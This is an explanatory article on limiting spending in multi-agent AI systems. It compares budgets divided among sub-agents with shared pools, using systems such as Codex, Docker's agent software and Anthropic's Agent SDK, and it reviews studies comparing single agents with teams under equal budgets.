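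With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model, the final version solved 88.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 95.0 per cent for a single agent with the same 50 calls. Yao attributes the shortfall to the parent's decisions, which interrupt the long, continuous work that the hardest proofs need. Since both set-ups had the same total budget, the result gives reason to doubt that splitting this kind of task helps, but it provides little evidence about where a sub-agent's budget should come from.

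One of Yao's smaller trials with the first design comes closer to answering that question. Yao adjusted each sub-agent's turn allowance according to the number of sub-agents, so that every round used a similar amount of the total. On small batches of problems, any difference this made was within the normal variation between runs.

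## The case for dividing the parent's budget among its sub-agents

Yao's runs stayed within 50 model calls because the software counted every agent's calls toward one total. Dividing the budget enforces a total limit without a shared count, because no agent can give its sub-agents more than it has left. The agents together therefore never hold more than the root budget, however they split the task.

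When a parent divides its own budget among its sub-agents, launching another one doesn't increase the total that can be spent. A purchasing agent with $10 left can give a sub-agent at most $10. If an altered web page leads it to launch 500 sub-agents, they have to share whatever it had left. The owner therefore knows the largest possible bill without having to predict or limit the number of sub-agents.

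A divided budget also makes it clear who approved each payment. The snack buyer's $90 is part of the $500 the firm granted for the workshop. If the purchasing agent issued a new grant instead, it would be approving money that nobody had given it. This matters most to an owner who, like Zhu and Wang, treats a budget as an authorization and not only as a way to control costs.

Each check is also local, because a parent launching a sub-agent needs only its own balance, not the number of other agents or what they have spent. The printing company's agent could divide its fee among its own sub-agents without reporting to the firm, and spending would still stay within the firm's total.

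### The rule and its proof

Suppose agent A has a budget B_A, uses an amount c_A itself and gives its k children budgets of B_1 to B_k. The conservation rule is:

c_A + B_1 + B_2 + … + B_k ≤ B_A

The rule applies separately to each resource, so spare dollars can't make up for a shortage of tool calls. In *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026) apply it to six quantities: rounds of the agent's loop, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. They prove that if every parent follows the rule, the whole tree stays within the root budget.

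The proof works upwards from the agents with no children. An agent with no children uses only c_A, and the software stops it at B_A, so it stays within its budget. If an agent's children each stay within their budgets, counting everything below them, then the agent and its descendants can use at most c_A + B_1 + … + B_k. By the rule, that is no more than B_A, so this agent's total also stays within its budget. Repeating the step for each parent up to the first agent shows that all the agents together stay within the root budget, for any depth and any fan-out.

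Dividing the parent's budget doesn't cap total spending if the rule leaves out what the parent itself spends. Talluri and colleagues first try a weaker rule, which requires only that the children's budgets add up to no more than the parent's. The parent could then hand out its whole budget and spend the same amount itself. This is how the workshop's agents could spend $1,500 when the grants in each layer added up to $500.

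The same gap appears in the paper's worked example. The orchestrator has 30 rounds and 100 tool calls, and the budgets of its three children add up to exactly 30 rounds and 100 tool calls. This passes the weaker test, but under the full rule the orchestrator would have no rounds or tool calls left for itself.

The rule also has to limit the sum of the children's budgets. If it only required that no child get more than its parent, five buyers with $499 each would pass and could spend $2,495 in total. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a proposal for limiting what agents can do on a user's behalf, states its rule in this per-child form, with ceilings that can only decrease from one agent to the next. Its software also records earlier actions for the whole session, and any limit on the total would have to come from that record.

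A parent should not be able to give a child a negative budget. In *Concordat*, a software library for controlling agents (Sikaroudi, 2026), a parent that hands over work also hands over part of its budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $500 could give a child minus $100 and end up with $600. The two balances would still add up to $500, but the pair could spend $600 because the child can't spend less than nothing. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version. The library also prevents a parent with a limited amount of a resource from giving a child an unlimited amount of it.

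### The workshop budget, divided

The purchasing agent can keep $50 of its $500 in reserve and give each of its 5 buyers $90. Each buyer keeps $30 and gives $20 to each of its 3 sub-agents, which look into suppliers.

| Agents | Number | Each receives | Each keeps | Kept by the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | 1 | $500 | $50 | $50 |
| Buyers | 5 | $90 | $30 | $150 |
| Supplier checkers | 15 | $20 | $20 | $300 |
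| Total | 21 | | | $500 |

These same 21 agents could spend $10,500 if each received a new grant of $500. To add a fourth supplier checker, the snack buyer would have to pay for it out of its own $30 or give each checker less.

### How Agent Contracts divides a budget

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) contains the fullest proposal for choosing the shares. Each contract specifies an agent's inputs, required outputs, permitted tools, resource limits, time limit, success criteria and stopping conditions. An orchestrator writes a subcontract for each worker, and the workers' combined budgets may not exceed the orchestrator's.

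Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. All eight could limit how many rounds an agent runs, but none enforced a conservation rule to keep the combined budgets of an agent's sub-agents within its own.

In one reported case, a research system ran four agents with no budget. Two of them got stuck asking each other for clarification, and the loop ran for eleven days and cost $47,000. An enforced limit on the total would have ended the loop sooner, but a divided budget would also have let the other two agents continue, because the looping agents would have used up only their own shares.

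Before dividing the budget, the orchestrator sets aside a reserve, typically 10 to 15 per cent of the total, for coordination and unexpected costs. For the workshop, that would be $50 to $75. The reserve also gives the orchestrator money for its own work, which the full conservation rule requires.

Ye and Tan offer three ways to divide the rest:

- Equal shares suit a job whose parts are of unknown difficulty. With a reserve of $50, each of the five buyers gets $90.
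- Proportional shares follow an estimate of how much each part needs. If the purchasing agent gives the handouts a weight of 4, the snacks 2 and the other three purchases 1 each, every unit of weight is worth $50. The handouts buyer then gets $200, the snack buyer $100 and the others $50 each.
- With negotiated shares, the workers ask for what they need and a coordinator decides, with a cap on each request so that nobody claims too much.

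Proportional division depends on estimates of what each part of a job needs. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) uses a model to estimate how much each phase gains from more money. Negotiated division gives the agents closest to the work some influence over the split, but they also have to request their shares before they have done much of the work.

### No violations, but 56,000 tokens against a share of 40,000

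Ye and Tan tested the conservation rule on 50 research topics in technology, science, business, health and society. For each topic, one agent did the research, a second analysed it and a third wrote the report. In one version, the three agents had shares adding up to no more than 100,000 tokens. They also had limits on particular tools (the researcher could make six web searches, for example), and their instructions included information about their budgets. In the other version, they had no limits.

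None of the 50 runs with budgets had a conservation violation, but in one of them an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it.

Both statements are true because they concern different quantities. Ye and Tan first define conservation as a limit on consumption, under which the agents together may not use more than the total. But their experiment tested allocations, checking that the agents' shares didn't add up to more than the total. The shares in that run met this condition before any agent started, and an agent that overspends doesn't change anyone's share. The software also enforced the condition whenever it allocated a share. Zero violations therefore shows that this check worked, but not that the agents kept to their shares.

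Ye and Tan do not report how many tokens the other two agents used, so that run may have exceeded its total of 100,000. It stayed within the limit if those two agents used no more than 44,000 between them. If they were allocated the remaining 60,000 and used all of it, the run reached 116,000.

An agent can exceed its budget because the software can count the tokens a model call used only after the call has finished. It can block the next call, but it can't stop a large one from going over. In this case the excess was 16,000 tokens, more than a reserve of 10 or even 15 per cent of the total would have covered.

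A panel of language models also graded the reports, and the grades varied much less when the agents had budgets, with a standard deviation of 1.75 rather than 9.07. Much of that difference came from one failed run without budgets. When that run is excluded, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) was only 1.4 times as high without budgets as with them, and Ye and Tan put the probability of a real difference at 88.5 per cent.

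This is not much of an argument for dividing a budget, because the alternative in the test was no budget at all. A shared pool of 100,000 tokens might have prevented the same failure. The tool limits and the information about budgets could also explain part of the difference. (The paper's other experiments, on code review and reasoning effort among other things, don't test how to divide a budget among sub-agents.)

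### Keeping each agent within its share

The proof that divided budgets limit the whole tree depends on every agent stopping in time, and the 56,000-token agent didn't. To avoid this problem, Talluri and colleagues assume that each tool call uses a fixed, known amount of the budget. If that amount varies, they say, the guarantee applies only to the expected total, and a single run can exceed the budget.

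They also sketch a formula for how likely an overrun is, which is useful for large overruns but not for ordinary overspending. With their suggested figures of up to 50 steps and at most 6,000 tokens per step, the formula puts the chance of exceeding the budget by 100,000 tokens at no more than about 1 in 67,000. For an excess of 10,000 tokens, it shows only that the chance is below about 89 per cent.

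Khan's software uses a stricter method. Before each call, it sets aside a cautious estimate of what the call will use, and it refuses the call if the balance can't cover that estimate. In tests with delegation, none of 60 runs exceeded its total budget and none of 180 sub-agents exceeded its share.

Khan also uses a feature of the programming language Rust to protect the handover. Code in which a parent gives away a budget and then uses it again won't compile. Khan claims only that nobody can use the same budget twice, not that every dollar stays accounted for. A program may lose track of a child's budget, but that money then goes unspent, so spending stays within the total. In a direct comparison, Khan's software performed about as well as Agent Contracts and a simple counter written in Python. A correctly written counter enforces the same limit, so the advantage of the Rust version is that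 it prevents programming mistakes.

### Checking the whole plan before the first model call

Talluri and colleagues built a coding system that applies the conservation rule before any model runs. The software first examines the relevant code to determine how many agents the task needs. A change to one file may need only one agent, while a change across many files gets several. The software then lists every agent and its budget in a plan, and checks the rule at each parent in a single pass. If any parent's allocations break the rule, the software rejects the plan at no model cost.

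A system that checks budgets only while agents are running can detect a problem too late. Talluri and colleagues describe an orchestrator that uses up its whole budget and then launches a child with a budget of its own. They argue that a check on consumption would detect the overrun only after the child's first call. This criticism applies to systems that add up spending afterwards, but not to systems that deduct the child's budget from the parent's at launch, because those would refuse to launch the child. Even then, the orchestrator would already have spent its whole budget on a plan it couldn't finish, which a check before the run could have prevented.

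Nobody knows before the run how much of the budget a parent will use itself, so the plan has to set a maximum for it, like the purchasing agent's $50. The plan also has to list every agent, which suits a fixed sequence such as writing, testing and reviewing code. Anthropic's research system fits less well because its lead agent may launch more sub-agents after reading the first results, and every such change would need a new check.

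A large plan can be checked in parts. Talluri and colleagues show that if two plans each pass the check under their own budgets, they can run side by side under the sum of those budgets without another check of their contents. The purchasing agent could have the handouts plan checked separately and then treat it as a single $90 item.

The check adds up the sub-agents' seconds along with their other resources, which makes sense for working time but not for a deadline that parallel agents share.

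The evidence so far concerns speed more than budgets. The system built a plan for 20 tasks in less than a hundredth of a millisecond. It also completed five multi-step coding jobs, two of them with deliberate faults, but in a simplified test environment. The researchers left full runs on standard coding tests for future work.

### Lending a budget instead of giving it away

An orchestrator that plans as it goes can apply the rule each time it launches a sub-agent. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software from researchers at Amazon that runs agents and enforces their permissions. Each agent's budget, called fuel, is a number of model calls. A parent lends some of its fuel to each child, and the software refuses any loan larger than what the parent has left. When a child retires, its loan returns to the parent.

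Counting model calls avoids the problem of the 56,000-token agent, because every call uses exactly one unit of fuel, and this is known before the call starts. But calls differ in price, so the bill can still far exceed what the owner wanted, as it did in Khan's tests with a retrying agent.

L3M is written in Lean, a programming language in which people can also prove statements about the code. One of its theorems is that after a parent lends fuel from its budget to several children in one operation, the children's limits and the parent's remaining fuel add up to no more than the parent's original limit. The paper presents this as a guarantee that a whole subtree can't spend more than its root's budget, but adds that the proof covers only one batch of loans. Extending it to a whole run would require a further proof about later loans, returns and updates.

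Returning unused calls to the parent needs the most care. Suppose a parent lends all of its 100 calls to a child that makes 80 calls and retires. The parent should get 20 back. If the software restored all 100, the parent could lend them again, and the tree could make 180 calls on a budget of 100. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the moment of lending. The paper's experiments don't test this either, since they measure the effects of restricting tools and reviewing actions.

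### When the shares become too small

Every layer of sub-agents divides the same money again. Suppose each agent keeps 10 per cent of what it receives and divides the rest equally among five children. Each child then gets 18 per cent of its parent's amount. If the top agent starts with $500, the agents in the five layers below it get $90, $16.20, $2.92, 52 cents and 9 cents each. If an owner set OpenClaw to its maximum of five layers and kept its default limit of five children per agent, the last layer of a full tree would contain 3,125 agents with 9 cents each. The budget for the whole tree would still be $500, but most of these agents couldn't do anything useful.

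Setting money aside before each call makes small shares even less useful. Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times what a call costs. An agent with 9 cents might be unable to make a 2-cent call because the estimate is 10 cents. Khan offers more accurate estimates, but the most accurate adds about one to two seconds to each call.

Communication between the agents also uses part of the budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each message twice in its model, because one agent has to write it and another has to read it. If the budget is 100,000 tokens and each parent and child exchange one message of 1,000 tokens, the 21 agents in the workshop tree send 20 messages. These use 40,000 tokens and leave each agent about 2,900 for its work. With only the purchasing agent and its five buyers, the messages use 10,000 tokens and leave each agent 15,000.

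A minimum share prevents the worst of this. If the firm requires every agent to start with at least $20 of its own to spend, its $500 can support at most 25 agents at a time. Without a minimum, the conservation rule would allow 50,000 agents with a cent each. A parent that can't afford the minimum has to do the work itself. This may not make the results worse, since Yao's single agent solved more problems than a parent and its sub-agents did with the same 50 calls.

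Sometimes a shallower tree is better. The workshop's other limit is 40 tool calls, and launching 20 sub-agents uses half of them. Suppose the purchasing agent launches 5 buyers and gives each 7 calls. If a buyer launches 3 supplier checkers, it can give each of them one call, enough to look at one page, and has one left for itself. If it launches none, it can use its 7 calls to make two enquiries with each of three suppliers and place an order.

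### When the money is in the wrong place

Shares can also add up to enough money but go to the wrong agents. In the divided workshop budget, the 15 supplier checkers hold $300, or 60 per cent of the money, although they only compare suppliers. The buyers have $30 each, which is less than the $160 the handouts cost.

Much of this comes from dividing the budget poorly at the start. If a supplier check costs about $1 in model use, each checker could manage with $2, and each buyer would keep $84. But the handouts buyer would still be short, and the purchasing agent may not have known what a check costs when it set the shares.

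Ye and Tan's answer is for finished agents to return what they didn't use. In their formula, the money available for new shares is the reserve plus the unspent part of every finished agent's share. Suppose the $20 checkers each spend $1 and return $19. The handouts buyer then has its own $30 plus $57 from its checkers, or $87, and so does the name-badge buyer. The badges cost $40, so the badge buyer finishes and returns $47. The purchasing agent now has $97, including its reserve. It passes $73 to the handouts buyer, which can then pay the $160, and keeps $24. (This leaves out the model costs of the purchasing agent and the buyers.) The tree never holds more than the $500 that the firm approved.

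The formula must also subtract money that the orchestrator has already passed on. Otherwise, software that followed it literally would still show $97 after the $73 had gone to the handouts buyer, and the purchasing agent could promise the same money to someone else. Returning money after a failure is also risky because, as Zhu and Wang point out, an agent whose budget has gone back to its parent may turn out to have spent it after all.

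Timing also matters. The handouts buyer could place its order because the badge buyer had already finished. If the handouts buyer had been ready first, it would have had to wait or stop, even though the badge buyer held money it would never need.

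## The case for one pool shared by every agent in the run

With a shared pool, the handouts buyer could have placed its $160 order as soon as it was ready, because no money would have been reserved for the badge buyer.

Docker argues that giving each agent its own allowance would defeat the purpose of a limit, because a run could use N times the limit by launching N sub-agents. The limit would be least effective in runs with many agents, which need it most. Docker's software therefore counts every agent's usage against one budget.

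This is a good argument against new grants, but it doesn't favour a pool over a divided budget, which also keeps the total fixed. The case for a pool over fixed shares is that the owner and the orchestrator have fewer decisions to make.

### No shares to forecast

A divided budget relies on estimates that are often poor. Vaughan (2026), in *Where Do Your Tokens Go*, cites research on coding agents in which experts' ratings of a task's difficulty only weakly matched the amount of computing it used. Vaughan concludes that neither the developer nor the model can reliably forecast how much computing a task will use, and recommends limits that apply during the run.

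The owner of a pool still has to choose the total, but the total is easier to estimate than the individual shares because errors in the parts partly cancel out. Suppose each of the five workshop purchases typically differs from its estimated cost by $30 (one standard deviation), and the errors are independent. The total then typically differs by $30 × √5, or about $67. A margin of one standard deviation would take $150 if added to each share separately, but only about $67 in a pool. The saving shrinks if one cause, such as a rise in delivery charges, affects every purchase.

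A shared pool also leaves no unspent money with an agent that has finished. The software doesn't have to return any, so it can't return too much by mistake.

A shared pool also needs only one figure. The divided workshop budget needed an amount for each of the 21 agents, and adding a sub-agent would have meant changing some of those amounts. With a pool, the purchasing agent can launch another supplier checker without changing any figures. This suits orchestrators that plan as they go, like the one in Anthropic's research system.

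### Docker's run-wide and named budgets

A run-wide budget in Docker's software covers the first agent and all the sub-agents it hands work to. One of Docker's examples allows $0.50, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes of work, and the run stops when it crosses any of these limits.

A developer can also define budgets by name and list the ones that each agent draws on. In another of Docker's examples, a main agent and a researcher both list a budget called "shell-work", which allows $0.03 and 8,000 tokens. The two agents can spend $0.03 between them, not $0.03 each. The researcher also lists a budget called "research", which allows one minute of work. If a developer misspells a budget's name, the software reports an error instead of leaving the agent without a limit.

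Agents that list different names have separate pots. The workshop firm could give the handouts buyer a $200 pot, let the other four buyers share a $250 pot, and also set a $500 budget for the whole run.

But these separate budgets don't protect one agent's work from another agent's waste. When any budget runs out, named or run-wide, Docker's software stops the whole run. If the other buyers used up their $250, the handouts buyer would stop too, even if it hadn't spent any of its own $200.

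Pooling works less well for time than for money. Docker adds up the time all agents spend on their turns, so five agents working in parallel for two minutes would use ten minutes of the limit. Anthropic counts overlapping work once in sessions on its own servers, so the same work would count as two minutes.

A pool also limits only the spending that the software counts against it. Docker gives each unrelated session its own budget, so ten sessions could together spend ten times the limit. Docker's server keeps its counts in memory, so they reset to zero when it restarts, even if the user resumes a saved conversation. Docker doesn't enforce budgets on agents that run through external software, just as the workshop firm's pool wouldn't cover the printing company's agent.

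### The shared ledger in Codex

OpenAI is developing a shared token budget for Codex. A contributor to the Codex code, rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*, set out the budget's configuration. One balance covers every agent in a "rollout", meaning the main agent's session and everything launched within it. According to Daniel Vaughan, sub-agents have no allocation of their own.

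Codex charges this balance each time a model response finishes. The charge is:

output tokens × output weight + input tokens × input weight

The example in rka-oai's proposal weights output tokens at 1.0 and input tokens at 0.1. A response with 2,000 output tokens and 30,000 input tokens counts as 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 weighted tokens. A balance of 100,000 would cover 20 such responses.

Vaughan gives these weights as the defaults, but rka-oai and OpenAI's *示例配置*, a Chinese-language page of sample Codex settings, give 1.0 for both. With both weights at 1.0, the same response takes 32,000 from the balance, and three of them leave 4,000.

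The weights also affect which agents use up the pool fastest. Suppose one sub-agent reads 60,000 tokens and writes 500, while another reads 10,000 and writes 5,000. With the default weights, the first draws 60,500 tokens from the pool and the second 15,000. With an input weight of 0.1, they draw 6,500 and 6,000. An owner who wants the token budget to track spending should set the weights to match the model's prices.

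As agents use up the balance, Codex adds a reminder of how much is left to each agent's conversation before its next request to the model. By default, it does this each time the agents use another 10 per cent of the limit. Vaughan describes a newer setting that lets the owner choose which balances trigger a reminder, such as 50,000 and 10,000 tokens. Codex also repeats the balance after it summarises a long conversation, because the earlier reminder may no longer be in the agent's context.

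As rka-oai explained in *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)* (2026), Codex aborts an agent's turn after the response that exhausts the shared balance, and does the same after every later response to any agent in the run. Agents already waiting for a response can receive it first, so the total may go somewhat over the limit. The orchestrator's turn is aborted too, even if it hasn't yet combined the results.

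OpenAI's sample settings list the feature as under development and off by default. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* defines "under development" as "Not ready for use" and advises against using such features. The ledger is therefore useful as a worked-out design, but it isn't yet evidence that pools work well in everyday use.

### The spending cap in Anthropic's Agent SDK

The dollar cap in the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, is a simpler pool. It applies to a query, meaning a single call that starts an agent and all the work that follows, including work by sub-agents.

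In Anthropic's example with a $5 cap, a query that finishes below the cap returns a success message with the estimated cost. A query that reaches the cap returns the error "error_max_budget_usd" with a cost of $5 or more, and the developer's own error-handling code then runs. This behaviour requires version 0.3.219 or later of the toolkit for TypeScript, or 0.2.127 or later for Python. Anthropic warns that earlier versions lack some of the limits on sub-agents or have different defaults.

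A developer can also misjudge how much of the cap is left by watching the usage figure for each turn. When one query carries several messages from the user, that figure leaves out the sub-agents' usage, according to Anthropic. It could therefore be low even when the sub-agents have spent most of the $5. The estimated total cost includes their usage.

Spending can also exceed the cap in long conversations. Anthropic says that the "/clear" command, which resets the conversation, resets the budget too. An application that cleared its conversation twice during a query could therefore spend about $15 under a $5 cap. There is no obvious reason why a new context should bring a new allowance.

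### How one sub-agent can starve the rest

The main objection to a pool is that one agent can use it up before the others finish. Suppose a research run has a pool of 100,000 tokens. The orchestrator uses 5,000 to plan the work and launches four sub-agents that should need 15,000 each. Combining their findings into a report should take another 20,000. The expected total is 85,000, so the pool looks large enough.

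Three of the sub-agents work as expected and use 5,000 tokens a minute each. The fourth follows one irrelevant link after another and uses 15,000 a minute. When the first three finish after three minutes, they have used 45,000 tokens in total, and the fourth has used another 45,000. Only 5,000 tokens remain for a report that needs 20,000, so the owner has paid for three useful sets of findings but gets no report.

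A faster runaway sub-agent would do more damage. At 30,000 tokens a minute, it would reduce the balance to 5,000 tokens after two minutes, before any of the other sub-agents had finished.

With fixed shares of 15,000 tokens, the runaway agent would have stopped after one minute. The other three would have finished, and the orchestrator would have had 35,000 tokens left for a report covering three of the four topics.

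The final report is especially at risk because it comes last, and every earlier overrun reduces what is left for it. Launching more sub-agents at once adds to the risk, as it did for the Codex user who ran out of weekly allowance. The retry loops in Khan's catalogue give some reason to expect runaway spending, but the catalogue doesn't show how often one agent's loop left others without money.

### A limit for each agent inside the pool

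The owner can keep the pool and also limit how much each agent may take from it. Before each payment, the software would check the agent's limit and the pool's balance, and refuse the payment if either was too low.

These sub-limits can add up to more than the pool without raising the total the agents can spend. In the workshop, each of the five buyers could have a limit of $200 inside the $500 pool. The limits add up to $1,000, but the buyers can't spend more than $500 together, because every payment also reduces the pool. In general, if the pool is P and the agents' limits are L₁ to Lₙ, the most they can spend is the smaller of P and L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ.

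With these limits, the handouts buyer can pay its $160 even if nobody predicted that cost. Suppose the badges cost $40, the cables $50 and the stationery $40, and the snack buyer wastes its full $200. That leaves $300 in the pool, enough for the other four purchases, which total $290. If the cable buyer also wasted $200, only $100 would be left, which isn't enough for the handouts.

So a sub-limit caps how much each agent can take, but doesn't promise that agent anything. The amount a buyer can count on is what remains if the other four all spend up to their limits:

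| Limit for each buyer | Sum of the five limits | Most the buyers may spend | What each buyer can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $500 | $500 | $100 |
| $110 | $550 | $500 | $60 |
| $125 | $625 | $500 | $0 |
| $200 | $1,000 | $500 | $0 |

With limits of $100 each, the pool works like equal fixed shares and can strand money in the same way. Raising the limits to $125 removes the guarantee completely. With 20 agents instead of five, the equal share is $25, and a limit of about $26.32 is enough to remove the guarantee. An owner who wants flexibility therefore has to accept some risk of starvation, and can set the limits according to how many runaway agents the job should survive.

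Each limit also has to cover the agent's own sub-agents. If it doesn't, a snack buyer with a $200 limit could launch three supplier checkers with $200 each, and they could empty the pool. Total spending still couldn't exceed the pool, but the other buyers could be left with no money.

When one agent reaches its limit, the others should also be able to keep working. In Docker's software, a developer can set sub-limits by giving each agent its own named budget under the run-wide one, but reaching any of them stops the run, so the other agents can't use the remaining money. Claude Code's turn limit is closer to what a shared pool requires, because it stops only one sub-agent while the dollar cap still applies to the whole query. The turn limit doesn't track spending, though, so a sub-agent with a few very expensive turns could still use a large part of the pool.

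### Money held back for the final report

The owner could also reserve part of the pool for the orchestrator. In the research example, the sub-agents would have to stop when the balance fell to 20,000 tokens, the amount needed for the report.

The reserve leaves the orchestrator enough tokens to write its report, but it doesn't ensure that the sub-agents can finish the work the report depends on. With the runaway using 15,000 tokens a minute, the sub-agents would reach the reserve after two and a half minutes. The three good ones would each have used 12,500 tokens and still need 2,500 more, so the orchestrator would have to write its report from unfinished findings.

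A limit of 25,000 tokens for each sub-agent would fix this. The runaway would stop there, and the other three would finish with 15,000 each. Including the 5,000 for planning, the run would have used 75,000 tokens, leaving enough for the report. If two sub-agents ran away, the other two would together fall 5,000 tokens short, but the reserve would still leave 20,000 for the report. The sub-limit and the reserve therefore work better together than either does alone.

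A reserve brings back some forecasting, because the owner has to estimate how much of the pool the report will use. Ye and Tan's usual reserve of 10 to 15 per cent would be too small here. The report also uses more when the sub-agents send back more, so a limit on the length of their findings would make the reserve easier to set.

Current systems don't make it easy to reserve tokens for the orchestrator's report. In Docker's software, the four sub-agents could share a named budget of 75,000 tokens under a run-wide budget of 100,000. But if they used up the 75,000, the whole run would stop and the orchestrator couldn't spend the remaining tokens on the report. The Codex ledger has a single limit for all agents, with no setting for a reserve.

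With Anthropic's toolkit, a developer could approximate a reserve by making two calls. The first would do the research with a $4 cap, and the second would resume the same session with a $1 cap to write the report. This works because each cap covers only its own call's spending. The developer would have to write code that starts the second call when the first ends with a budget error, and the report could only use findings that had already reached the orchestrator.

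### Showing agents the balance

If agents could see the pool running low, they might use less of it. Codex's reminders are meant to make this possible, but an agent needs to know more than the balance to share a pool sensibly. A sub-agent that sees 50,000 tokens left can't tell from that figure how much the other sub-agents need, or the orchestrator needs for the report. The figure also goes out of date quickly. If nine other agents each use 5,000 tokens before the sub-agent's next request, only 5,000 remain.

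The reminders may also come too late. With a limit of 100,000 tokens and the default weights, the response that counted as 32,000 would pass three of the 10 per cent marks at once. After three such responses, a reminder would show 4,000 tokens left, too few for another response of that size. A sub-agent stuck in a loop may also ignore the reminder.

A person watching the run could step in. Docker's display shows how much of each budget has been used as the agents work, turning amber and then red as a limit approaches, and it can also show what each agent has cost. That would help the owner spot a runaway agent, but not in an unattended overnight run. Codex doesn't let users look up the balance, according to Vaughan's account of the software as of September 2026.

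The orchestrator is better placed to act than the other agents because in Codex it can close a sub-agent that uses too much. But Codex delivers the reminder with an agent's next request to the model, and an orchestrator makes no requests while it waits for its sub-agents. If it waits for all four to finish, it may not see a reminder until the runaway sub-agent has emptied the pool. It would have a better chance of acting in time if it resumed work whenever one sub-agent finished, or at set intervals, and checked the balance each time.

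## Does a fixed total make the work worse?

Divided budgets and shared pools both keep the total fixed, however many sub-agents an orchestrator launches. Supporters of new grants can object that extra sub-agents help because they bring extra computation, so ten agents that share one agent's budget may do no better than one. Supporters of a fixed total reply that agents waste much of the extra computation.

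If more computation does help, the firm can approve a larger root budget, such as $1,500 for a job that needs that much, and the agents can still divide or pool it. New grants have an advantage only if nobody can tell beforehand how much the job needs, or if money is more useful when it comes with extra agents.

Anthropic's 2025 account of its research system is often cited in favour of extra agents. It describes large gains from using several agents, but together they used many times the tokens of a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic for a figure of 15 times more tokens but doesn't give the baseline. Because Anthropic did not hold the budgets equal, its results don't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from doing more of it. According to *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems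 on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), Anthropic itself attributes much of the apparent advantage to the extra computation.

### One agent against several with the same budget

Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked independently and the software joined their outputs. In the others, they worked under an orchestrator, debated among themselves, or did both. Every design had the same maximum total number of rounds, so each agent in a team had fewer rounds than an agent working alone.

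The results depended heavily on the task. The table shows how much better or worse the teams scored than the single agent, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

| Task | Lowest reported change | Highest reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software faults | −15% | −2% |
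| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

A fixed total doesn't always cancel the benefit of sub-agents. On the financial tasks, the average score rose from 34.9 per cent with one agent to 63.1 per cent with an orchestrator and its team. The team's agents could look into different sources at the same time, whereas the single agent went through them one by one and didn't cover enough.

The Minecraft tasks had little work to divide. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials and built the wall in three turns. When a team did the same task, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did any necessary work.

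The budgets in this study were only loosely equal. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the orchestrated teams took 27.7 turns on average and the single agent 7.2. Both had the same maximum, but the single agent usually stopped well before reaching it. The study reports that reasoning tokens were matched at an average of about 4,800 per trial, but it doesn't describe a limit on each run. The software and command-line samples were also small, with 20 problems for each combination of model and design.

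### When messages lose information

Tran and Kiela used a stricter measure. They limited the thinking tokens a model writes while reasoning and did not count the prompt or the final answer. They tested four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families on questions that required connecting several facts. A single agent could use the whole budget in one line of reasoning, while the five team designs divided it among the steps of a plan, parallel subtasks, specialised roles, debaters or independent attempts.

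With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered an average of 39.0 per cent of questions correctly, and debate, the best team design, answered 38.0 per cent. With only 100 tokens, debate scored 37.0 per cent and the single agent 29.0 per cent, but that budget is too small for useful reasoning in either design. Tran and Kiela report that the single agent was either the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget above 100 tokens.

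There are exceptions within these averages. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 500 tokens, two of the team designs scored 66.0 per cent on one set of questions, against 60.0 per cent for the single agent. Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini call tends to show much less reasoning than its budget allows, while a team makes several calls and so shows more. The teams may therefore have done more thinking than the single agent under the same limit.

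They also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. If the team produces M from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a document can't reveal more about the answer than the document does. An ideal reader of C could always write the same summary and then answer from it, so it can do at least as well as a reader who sees only the summary.

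Real models, unlike ideal readers, can miss relevant facts in a long or cluttered context. A team that filters the material may then do better, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the single agent has access to all the information on which the team's messages are based. Sub-agents that search the web with their own context windows may together read far more than one window can hold, and in that case the inequality doesn't determine which approach does better. This may partly explain why teams did well on the financial tasks.

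### A shared token limit in customer service

The newest test, from October 2026, is also the closest to a shared pool. Yang and Shi used simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a second agent that used the company's database and a third that advised on policy. All three drew on one shared budget of output tokens. The researchers set this budget at four times the 75th percentile of a single agent's token use per conversation.

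Even with this generous limit, the team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the main technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average (95 per cent confidence interval 12 to 44 points).

Much of the loss came from running out of tokens. The team ran out in 34 per cent of conversations, and those conversations account for 74 per cent of the loss. To test whether the fixed total was responsible, Yang and Shi removed the limit for the three combinations in which the single agent was weakest. The team then roughly tied with the single agent in two of them and lost by 10 points in the third. In one of the ties it used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent. Yang and Shi didn't repeat the test for the other combinations, including the one with the biggest loss, where success fell from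 91.3 to 10.7 per cent and the team ran out of tokens in 68 per cent of conversations. A larger total might have helped a good deal there.

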